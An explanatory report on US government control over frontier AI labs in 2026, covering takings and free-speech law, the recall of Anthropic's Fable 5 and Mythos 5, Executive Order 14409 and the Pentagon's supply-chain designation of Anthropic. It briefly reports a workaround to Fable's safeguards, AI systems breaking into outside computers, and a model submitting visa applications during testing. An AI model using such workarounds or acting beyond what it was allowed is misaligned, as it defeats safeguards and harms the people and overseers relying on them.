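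The government does not always owe compensation when it regulates property. New York City used its landmarks law to stop the owners of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower on top of it, and in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), the Supreme Court decided that the city owed them nothing. To decide whether a regulation amounts to a taking, judges now weigh its economic impact on the owner, how much it upsets the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and whether it resembles a physical invasion or an ordinary adjustment of rights for the common good.

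Owners usually lose under this test, and AI labs probably would too. A 30-day review before release costs a lab little compared with the model's value. The 18 days in June cost Anthropic more, but in 2002 the Supreme Court held that even a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A permanent ban on selling a finished model would give the company a better claim, although the government would reply that investors in such a dangerous technology should have expected regulation.

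The government can therefore restrict a model at fairly low cost but would have to pay to take it. This gives officials a financial reason to prefer what Cheng and Katzke call soft nationalization.

### Code, weights and free speech

The trial court in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case treated source code as speech, and a federal appeals court in Cincinnati held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects it. The appeals court's decision still binds courts in four states. The protection has limits. In 2001 an appeals court in New York upheld an order against a hacker magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech, but found that the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

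That reasoning fits model weights well because nobody reads them. A narrow law against publishing especially dangerous weights would have a fair chance of surviving in court. A ban on papers about training methods would face much more resistance, because courts strongly disfavor censorship before publication.

Forced retraining also raises a compelled-speech problem. EFF, a digital-rights group, joined other organizations in a brief arguing that building a language model involves many expressive choices, and that making a company remove its guardrails forces the company to express something else. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, bases a similar argument on *303 Creative*, the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The argument is stronger for a model that writes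 essays than for one that identifies vehicles in satellite photographs.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's answers are its maker's speech. In 2024 it recognized that some algorithmic curation of social media posts is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that principle extends. In January 2025 it unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese parent sold it, largely out of deference to Congress on national security. A lab would therefore find it easier to resist an order from the president alone than one backed by Congress.

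### Suppose the president orders Anthropic to hand over its weights

If the president ordered Anthropic to deliver the weights of its best model to the Defense Department within a week, his lawyers would know from *Youngstown* not to rely on his constitutional powers alone. They would probably write the demand as a priority order under Title I of the Defense Production Act, if the Act was still in force, and offer to pay, which would make the demand look like a purchase rather than a seizure. They would add the allocation power as a second justification, because the Act's definition of "materials" includes products and the technical information that goes with them.

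The order would also let the government avoid the argument over forced retraining, because once the Defense Department had the weights, its own engineers could try to train the refusals out of the model.

In the February dispute, Bullock expected that the criminal penalties would lead a company to obey a Defense Production Act order under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Obeying first works badly if the order is for model weights, because Anthropic could never be sure of getting back every copy. It would need a judge to block the order before the week was over.

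Anthropic's best argument would be that it rents out access to Claude and doesn't sell the weights, so the order is for something the company doesn't supply. It would add that Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953. Its free-speech claim would be weaker than it would be against an order to retrain Claude, since handing over a file doesn't make the company say anything. The Fifth Amendment probably wouldn't stop the transfer either, because courts generally allow a taking when the owner can sue for compensation afterward.

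The result would depend on how much the government asked for:

- If the president cited no statute, Anthropic would very probably win, as the steel companies did.
- If he demanded faster or larger service from the existing model, the government would probably win.
- If he demanded a copy of the weights to run on military computers, the case would be close. It would turn partly on whether Anthropic already installed its models on government-controlled machines, which would make the order look like one for more of an existing product.
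- If he demanded the only copy, or ownership of the company, Anthropic would probably win, because nothing left in the Act clearly allows it.

A dispute might never reach a court ruling. Baker observes that the government can sometimes get a result through consultation just by having a legal power it could use, and Anthropic's negotiations over the June export letter fit that pattern.

If the government got the weights, a court would have to price them. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described Anthropic as a $380 billion company on February 27, 2026. The company has released much stronger models since then, so a court valuing it in December 2026 would probably start from a different number. Taking over the whole company at the February valuation would cost more than a third of annual US military spending.

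A copy of the weights should cost much less, because compensation depends on what the owner loses, not what the government gains. Anthropic would still have its own copy and its customers. The government would probably compare the order to an ordinary license and point to the Pentagon's 2025 contract with Anthropic, which was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic would say that the transfer had frightened away customers and investors and made theft more likely. If it proved that this had cut its value by 5%, the bill at the February valuation would be $19 billion, 95 times the contract's maximum value. If the weights leaked from a military computer, the company's loss would be larger, though it might struggle to prove that the government was liable.

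The government might also gain less than it expected from taking over a lab. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former lab employee writing as jhallard, imagines a dispute that begins with a demand for access and ends with the government in control of the company. The model that the government first obtains falls behind competing closed models within three months. Senior researchers then quit over later demands, and the lab loses its lead. This is a thought experiment, and employees might accept in a war what they would refuse in peacetime. But no power described here would let a president make Anthropic's researchers keep working on the next model.

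## How has White House oversight of frontier models changed since 2023?

In October 2023, the federal government began requiring reports from companies that planned to train the most powerful AI models. It dropped the requirement in January 2025 and asked little of the labs for the next fifteen months. Between April and December 2026, officials forced two models off the market for 18 days, persuaded a company to withhold a third model from the public, and agreed with six companies on dates for hiring safety auditors. No law required any of those companies to get permission to release a model.

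### Reports under Biden, voluntary tests under Trump

Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time. A company planning such a training run had to tell the Commerce Department about it, describe how it protected the weights, and hand over its safety-test results, but it did not have to wait for a reply. The Center for American Progress counts only two main kinds of regulation in the order, one for AI companies and one for cloud companies, and considers both small compared with what the Trump administration has since put together.

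Trump campaigned on repealing what he called Biden's "dangerous" order, and he revoked it on his first day in office. A second order that month directed three White House advisers to immediately review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. One was the special adviser for AI and crypto, a job filled by the venture capitalist David Sacks.

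CAISI's 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic outlasted Biden's order because they were deals with the companies and did not depend on it. Techyes' *Trump ai executive order* reports that the administration played down safety concerns while Sacks ran AI policy, but that Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. By then all three leading labs had agreed to government testing before release, though no executive order had called for it.

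### Mythos and the order Trump almost signed

The administration changed its mind after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model could find and exploit weaknesses in critical software. Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public, but the announcement implied that other developers would soon have models with the same abilities, and some might release them publicly. The Center for American Progress traces the June executive order directly to that announcement.

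By May the White House had drafted an AI order, which Politico published on May 22. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes a 90-day window in which the government would have access to the most capable models before release. According to Techyes, The New York Times described the window as anywhere from 14 to 90 days and the sharing as voluntary.

Trump was due to sign the draft on May 21 but called off the signing a few hours beforehand. BGR, a lobbying firm, writes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that he reportedly did so after Sacks, who had already left his White House job, raised concerns. PPC Land mentions wider industry resistance. Trump signed a similar order in private less than two weeks after calling off the ceremony, O'Brien reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another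 one* (2026).

Under the new version, the government asked for a month of early access. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reasonably calls it friendlier to business. But if the Times was right that the draft was also voluntary, the industry gained a shorter wait but could have refused under either version.

PPC Land also argues that the order revived the review Trump had abolished, because both presidents wanted the government to see powerful models before the public did. The two orders share that purpose, but their methods differ. Biden required information from every company whose training runs exceeded a fixed amount of computation, and asked nobody to delay a release. Under Trump's order, the government asks for the model itself and time to examine it, but companies may refuse. Biden's order selected models by training computation, which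 a company can estimate before it starts, while Trump's selects them by how well they hack, which nobody can measure until a model is at least partly trained.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

Much of the order concerns the government's own computers. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening the defenses of military and civilian networks. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Officials are to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the strongest models where appropriate. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

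The part that matters most to the labs is Section 3. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, 60 days to build a process with the following steps:

1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
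3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order calls for protections for confidentiality and intellectual property during this time.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

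Under this order, only hacking ability determines whether a model is a covered frontier model. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify.

The order's 30-day limit applies only to the period when the government has access to a model before trusted partners do, though many accounts describe it as the period before public release. Trusted partners get access next, and the order does not limit how long they may have the model before the public does. A lab that followed every step could therefore wait much longer than a month before selling its model to ordinary customers.

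Defenders of the order rely on the disclaimer of any mandatory licensing or preclearance at the end of Section 3. But the disclaimer limits only what officials may do under that section, and another section preserves every power that agencies already have by law. The order therefore does not rule out restricting a model by other means, such as export controls.

Breaking Defense (2026) adds that most of the system is voluntary but that companies cannot opt out of NSA oversight. The order does require the NSA to build its benchmarks whether or not companies agree, and the agency could presumably test any model already on sale. But the order does not require companies to hand over unreleased models, so the NSA depends on developers' cooperation to test the models that matter most.

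Three days later Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and to protect frontier models and data centers from foreign theft, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two documents as a "more cautious, custodial stance". That fits their focus on theft and hacking, though both are also meant to speed up the government's adoption of AI.

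### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order and well before the agencies had finished their framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model instead of answering them. Mythos 5 was the same model without some of those safeguards.

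Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups in the weeks before the launch, for thousands of hours in total. No tester found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once, but Anthropic admitted that somebody probably would find one eventually.

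The Commerce Department's export-control letter, which barred foreign nationals from both models, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone late that night (Fortune, 2026).

Officials and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said it had received only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without the workaround. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter said that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk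 of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The two explanations are compatible, since foreign spies would want a way around the safeguards. But only Lutnick's concern explains why Commerce also restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable to begin with. Axios reports that Commerce later assessed "diversion risks" before it allowed Mythos to be released again, which also suggests that the worry about foreign armies was more than a pretext. Outsiders still cannot judge how serious the danger was, because Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing it down and the government did not publish its evidence.

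The restriction surprised people who follow export controls because no earlier letter had cut off every foreigner from a product. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce often sends chip companies private letters about particular customers in China, and that a public rule frequently follows. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) wrote to Lutnick on June 18 that the action concerned one developer's technology but raised questions for the whole American AI industry. Axios adds that allied countries lost cyber capabilities they had been counting on.

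Anthropic objected to how the government acted but agreed that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It also warned that recalling models over such narrow flaws "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials treated every company this way. That is probably right if, as Anthropic suspects, no company can yet build a model that resists every attempt to trick it.

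### The terms on which the models came back

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick's follow-up letter of June 26 let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. In it, he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the license requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The government lifted the controls four days later, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) then announced that Fable 5 would be available worldwide from July 1.

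Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic brought the models back with added limits meant to address the government's concerns, and describes Fable's new safeguards as approved by the United States. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". Commerce kept its power to send another letter.

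### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day as Lutnick's letter. The company had shown the government the model and its launch plans beforehand and, at the government's request, began with a preview limited to a small group of trusted partners. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had intended an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

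It is unclear who chose the partners. OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government, which might mean only that officials received a list of names. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the partners as government-approved, and *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes them as vetted. If officials could reject a partner, they were deciding who could use a private company's product.

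The GPT-5.6 delay is better evidence of informal government power than the Anthropic recall, because Commerce had sent Anthropic a legal order and OpenAI apparently received only a request. The Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, since the recall was two weeks old and still partly in force. But a company also has ordinary reasons to keep regulators and a large customer happy, and public statements from OpenAI and Altman don't show how much fear influenced the decision.

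OpenAI's wait also came between release to trusted partners and release to everyone else, a stage for which the June order sets no time limit. With a limit, OpenAI would have known when it could launch without anyone's approval.

### The framework nobody has published

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to finish their voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They apparently finished about on time. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports that the White House went over it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on August 3 and 4. The administration then declined to make it public.

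Several senators wrote to the administration asking for details. On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the document (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret five weeks later, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covers, who is allowed to read it, and whether a company that takes part may still share its models with other governments. The last question matters in practice for a company like Anthropic, which had British officials test Fable before its launch.

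There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. A published hacking test would show attackers what the NSA looks for and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. Those reasons do not apply to the administrative terms, such as how long a review lasts, who may be a trusted partner and what a company can do if it disagrees. A smaller developer that was not at the August meetings may not know what officials would expect of it.

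### The Super Intelligence Force

Over the summer, companies also disclosed incidents in which AI systems had broken into outside computers. On September 29, Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which six companies had signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was nevertheless considering whether to give the accord legal force.

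Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, among its heads. Clayton is the chair, and Ferguson is a vice chair along with Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense, and Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist. Two of the four leaders therefore come from national security agencies, but Ferguson's agency polices ordinary business conduct.

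The task force had to deal with an incident almost immediately. A State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications while the company was testing it. The task force's four leaders responded by warning all AI companies that late notification, weak corrections and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael will build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Biden's order had required companies to report on training runs and safety tests, but not on things that went wrong.

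The task force adopted its charter on October 15. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, that started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the technology, which ends in mid-February 2027. It also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
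- biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

This goes well beyond the June order, which dealt only with hacking. But the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited and Stan relays. So the task force told companies that it would not tolerate certain conduct, but it did not create a rule against that conduct or name a penalty, though after June the labs could probably guess at the penalty.

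### The December deadlines

On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates for the accord's promises, which previously had none. The White House published the dates that evening in a post on X. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by December 31 each company will form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

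The promises remain voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and the audit itself has no deadline. The companies also write the standards that the auditors will presumably check them against. An independent auditor could still learn a good deal, and a company that had promised the president an audit would find it awkward to drop it. But the accord entitles the government to less information than Biden's reporting requirements did, because the auditor's findings go to the company's board.

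Trump's statements are a poor guide to where this is heading, because his talk of light regulation has changed little while his officials' actions have depended on the latest alarm. He came into office promising to do "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI, and he opened his June order by refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Ten days after he signed it, his Commerce Department shut off the most advanced product of a leading American lab. In September he told the companies to police themselves, while his staff considered making their promises legally binding.

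### Is this licensing by another name?

The Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that Trump has taken control of frontier releases. It argues that he has done so by deciding what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. It admits that no single step amounts to a licensing system but maintains that together they do. The events of June fit this description fairly well. OpenAI had a finished model and a launch plan but sold the model to the general public only after officials agreed.

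The Center also explains why an informal license might be worse than a formal one. Officials could delay one company's model while letting a competitor release its own, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family had invested. They could name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The Center offers no evidence that either has happened, but as long as the framework and the list of partners are secret, outsiders would have trouble finding out if either did.

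Defenders of the administration point first to the order's disclaimer. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the order as giving the government an "early look" at some powerful models. BGR, whose analysis quotes a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, calls a voluntary framework a workable place to start and points out that the order adds no mandatory regulation. Defenders could add that both interventions were short, since Fable 5 was back on sale within three weeks and GPT-5.6 reached the public in less than two. Nobody needs permission to train a model, and the accord leaves most safety work to the companies.

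They also point out, as critics tend to overlook, that the recall of Anthropic's models and the delay of GPT-5.6 both happened before the agencies had finished the framework. Both cases show how officials behaved without an agreed procedure. The framework may since have made such interventions rarer or more predictable, or just as possibly made them routine, and there is no way to tell without publication.

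A licensing system normally has three parts: a rule that everyone in the business needs permission, a standard that applicants can try to meet, and a penalty for going ahead without permission. The penalty clearly exists, since Commerce has used it. The standard also exists, but it is classified. The critics' case is weakest on the general rule, because the public evidence concerns two companies in a single month. The phrase "de facto licensing" is also prominent partly because Adam Conner wrote both the Center's article and the Lawfare article on the unpublished framework, though he notes that experts of different political views have described the system in the same way. The law firm Ropes & Gray, which has no obvious political stake, likewise told its clients that the voluntary framework had mandatory implications.

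"Light touch" is a worse description, however. Anthropic worked with the government on testing for weeks, launched its model, and had to withdraw it three days later because of a government letter that did not explain the specific concern. An official who can do that has more freedom than a licensing agency, even if he uses it less often. The labs face something closer to an occasional veto than to a licensing system. It may not affect most releases, but the labs cannot know in advance which one the government will stop.

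A lab could test how voluntary White House oversight is by releasing a model after officials had asked it to wait, but the risk of another export-control letter is a strong reason not to.

Both sides' arguments allow Congress a role. The Center concedes that the June recall may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants a law that lets presidents restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with public disclosure and a right to go to court. Anthropic asked for much the same thing on the night of the recall, and members of Congress have already introduced bills covering parts of the proposal.

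So far the government has mostly intervened in when a model is released and who may use it. The exception is Fable 5, which returned with extra safeguards that changed what it would do for users. Those safeguards dealt with hacking, which few people think a public chatbot should help with. The Center worries that officials could use the same leverage to secretly demand changes to what a model says on other subjects as a condition of its release.

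## Can the government dictate what a company's model will do?

The government can try to control what a lab's model is used for, how it behaves, or who may have it without owning the lab. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models restricted who could have them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began in the fall of 2025 as a disagreement over permitted uses. That dispute is the best-documented case of a lab refusing the government, because two lawsuits made both sides' emails and memos public.

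### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and later got a special version called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets on its own. Anthropic had only the contract to enforce these two limits, since it could not see what the military asked Claude or block a forbidden use. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger at the time, and gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review.

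In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the military platform GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Emil Michael, the undersecretary in charge of the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He said he was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

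Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values and founding purpose. A more reliable model would address the worry about mistakes, but not this objection based on the company's values.

Michael's March 2 memo accused Anthropic of wanting an approval role in military operations. He later explained that the company's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic probably meant this as a concession, but a commander could reasonably dislike having to call a software company during an operation.

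Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports in the court record that identify the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

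### The ultimatum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, an official finding that a supplier endangers government systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential. Both threats make sense only as ways to pressure Anthropic into accepting.

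Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the military. Hegseth then announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

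The formal documents that reached Anthropic on March 4 were narrower, covering only defense work. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The announcements had effects well beyond the Pentagon. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission all stopped using Claude within days, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be twenty times the most it could earn per year from its two-year, $200 million Pentagon agreement. Anthropic had an incentive to estimate high, but the comparison shows that most of the pressure came from the risk of losing other customers.

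### Two supply-chain laws

Hegseth relied on two statutes that sound alike but define the danger differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology that federal agencies buy |
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
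| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Designation struck down, August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Lin found nothing in § 3252 that would let Hegseth bar contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. When she asked about that ban at a hearing Lawfare covered, the government's lawyer said it was no longer in the case.

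Lin had already provisionally blocked the government's measures in March. The administration then withdrew its labels and let federal employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. In August she made her decision permanent, as Gellis and Masnick (2026) report. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had not given it a chance to respond first, and had misused § 3252. She noted that the only rationale in the government's files was Michael's four-page memo, which blamed the rising risk partly on Anthropic's growing hostility "through the press". By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access a deployed Claude. It also conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

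Lin's finding of retaliation rests on good evidence about timing and tone, since the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement and the announcements were full of complaints about the company's ideology. It is less certain that a quiet refusal would have gone unpunished. Lin reasoned that the same two limits had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a risk. But for most of that time the Pentagon had not asked Anthropic to remove them, so the lack of objections does not show how Hegseth would have reacted to a private refusal.

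She did not order the Pentagon to buy anything, and wrote that it may choose whatever AI supplier it likes.

### When a supplier's influence counts as a threat

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the other designation while the case went on. The court, as quoted by MeriTalk, weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology "during an active military conflict".

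The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) then upheld that designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" in the statute to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading, neither verb requires a bad motive. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to do certain things, and its restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing a task. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas assumed that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the law applies to what a supplier does, whatever its reasons.

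Anthropic replied that it has no remote "kill switch", and Lin had found that the company cannot change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. Katsas answered that the Pentagon will keep needing new versions, which Anthropic trains. He had made the same point at the May hearing, saying that AI would be totally different in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

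That is the majority's best argument, because a military that builds its plans around Claude depends on what Anthropic decides to train next. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, but tests can miss a behavior that appears only in rare situations. But the argument applies to every lab. OpenAI and Google also train their models to refuse some requests, so on Katsas's definitions they manipulate their products too. Anthropic differed by turning down a contract term, and the obvious response is to buy from someone else.

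Judge Karen Henderson dissented, having called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing. She argued that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that Congress meant deceptive hostile acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the law point to narrower threats.

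The statute's wording offers some support for each side. If any influence over a product is enough, the word "maliciously" adds almost nothing. But Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the earlier law says "an adversary", presumably for a reason. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the earlier law. On free speech, the two courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, while Katsas found that the government excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term.

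On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts turn down most such requests. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20. The government was expected to appeal Lin's decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

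Meanwhile, the Pentagon's ban on using Claude in its own systems, and in contractors' work on those systems, remains in effect. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Contractors that do stop would bring about part of the wider boycott that Lin struck down.

### What the other labs accepted

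Hegseth's January directive put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon AI contract. He told Amodei that the department's many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. By OpenAI's account, the agreement allows all lawful purposes but rules out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI also kept control of its own safety software and said it would run the models only in the cloud. Amodei told his staff that these protections were "safety theater", according to a leaked memo described in Lin's order.

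OpenAI's and Anthropic's limits on weapons sound alike but work differently. OpenAI's published contract language bars its models from independently directing weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can rewrite that policy, whereas Anthropic's limit would have stayed in force even if the policy changed. This difference let OpenAI say it had kept its red lines and Hegseth say no supplier had a veto.

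Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the Pentagon's standard without similar exceptions. In April, the press reported that Google had an agreement for classified work that lets the government use its models for any lawful purpose. The agreement reportedly says the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. None of the companies has published a full contract, so outsiders cannot check how much these promises restrict the government.

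### Conditions on what a model says

The Pentagon mostly wanted to control how it could use Claude, but an earlier Trump order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), concerns how models behave. It requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means its developer should not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers. The order's main example of such a judgment is support for diversity, equity and inclusion.

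Contracts must include these principles, and a supplier that breaks them can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. The order applies only to government purchases, and says the federal government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. It also allows exceptions for national security systems. A company can satisfy part of the neutrality rule by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions it gives its model, without handing over the weights.

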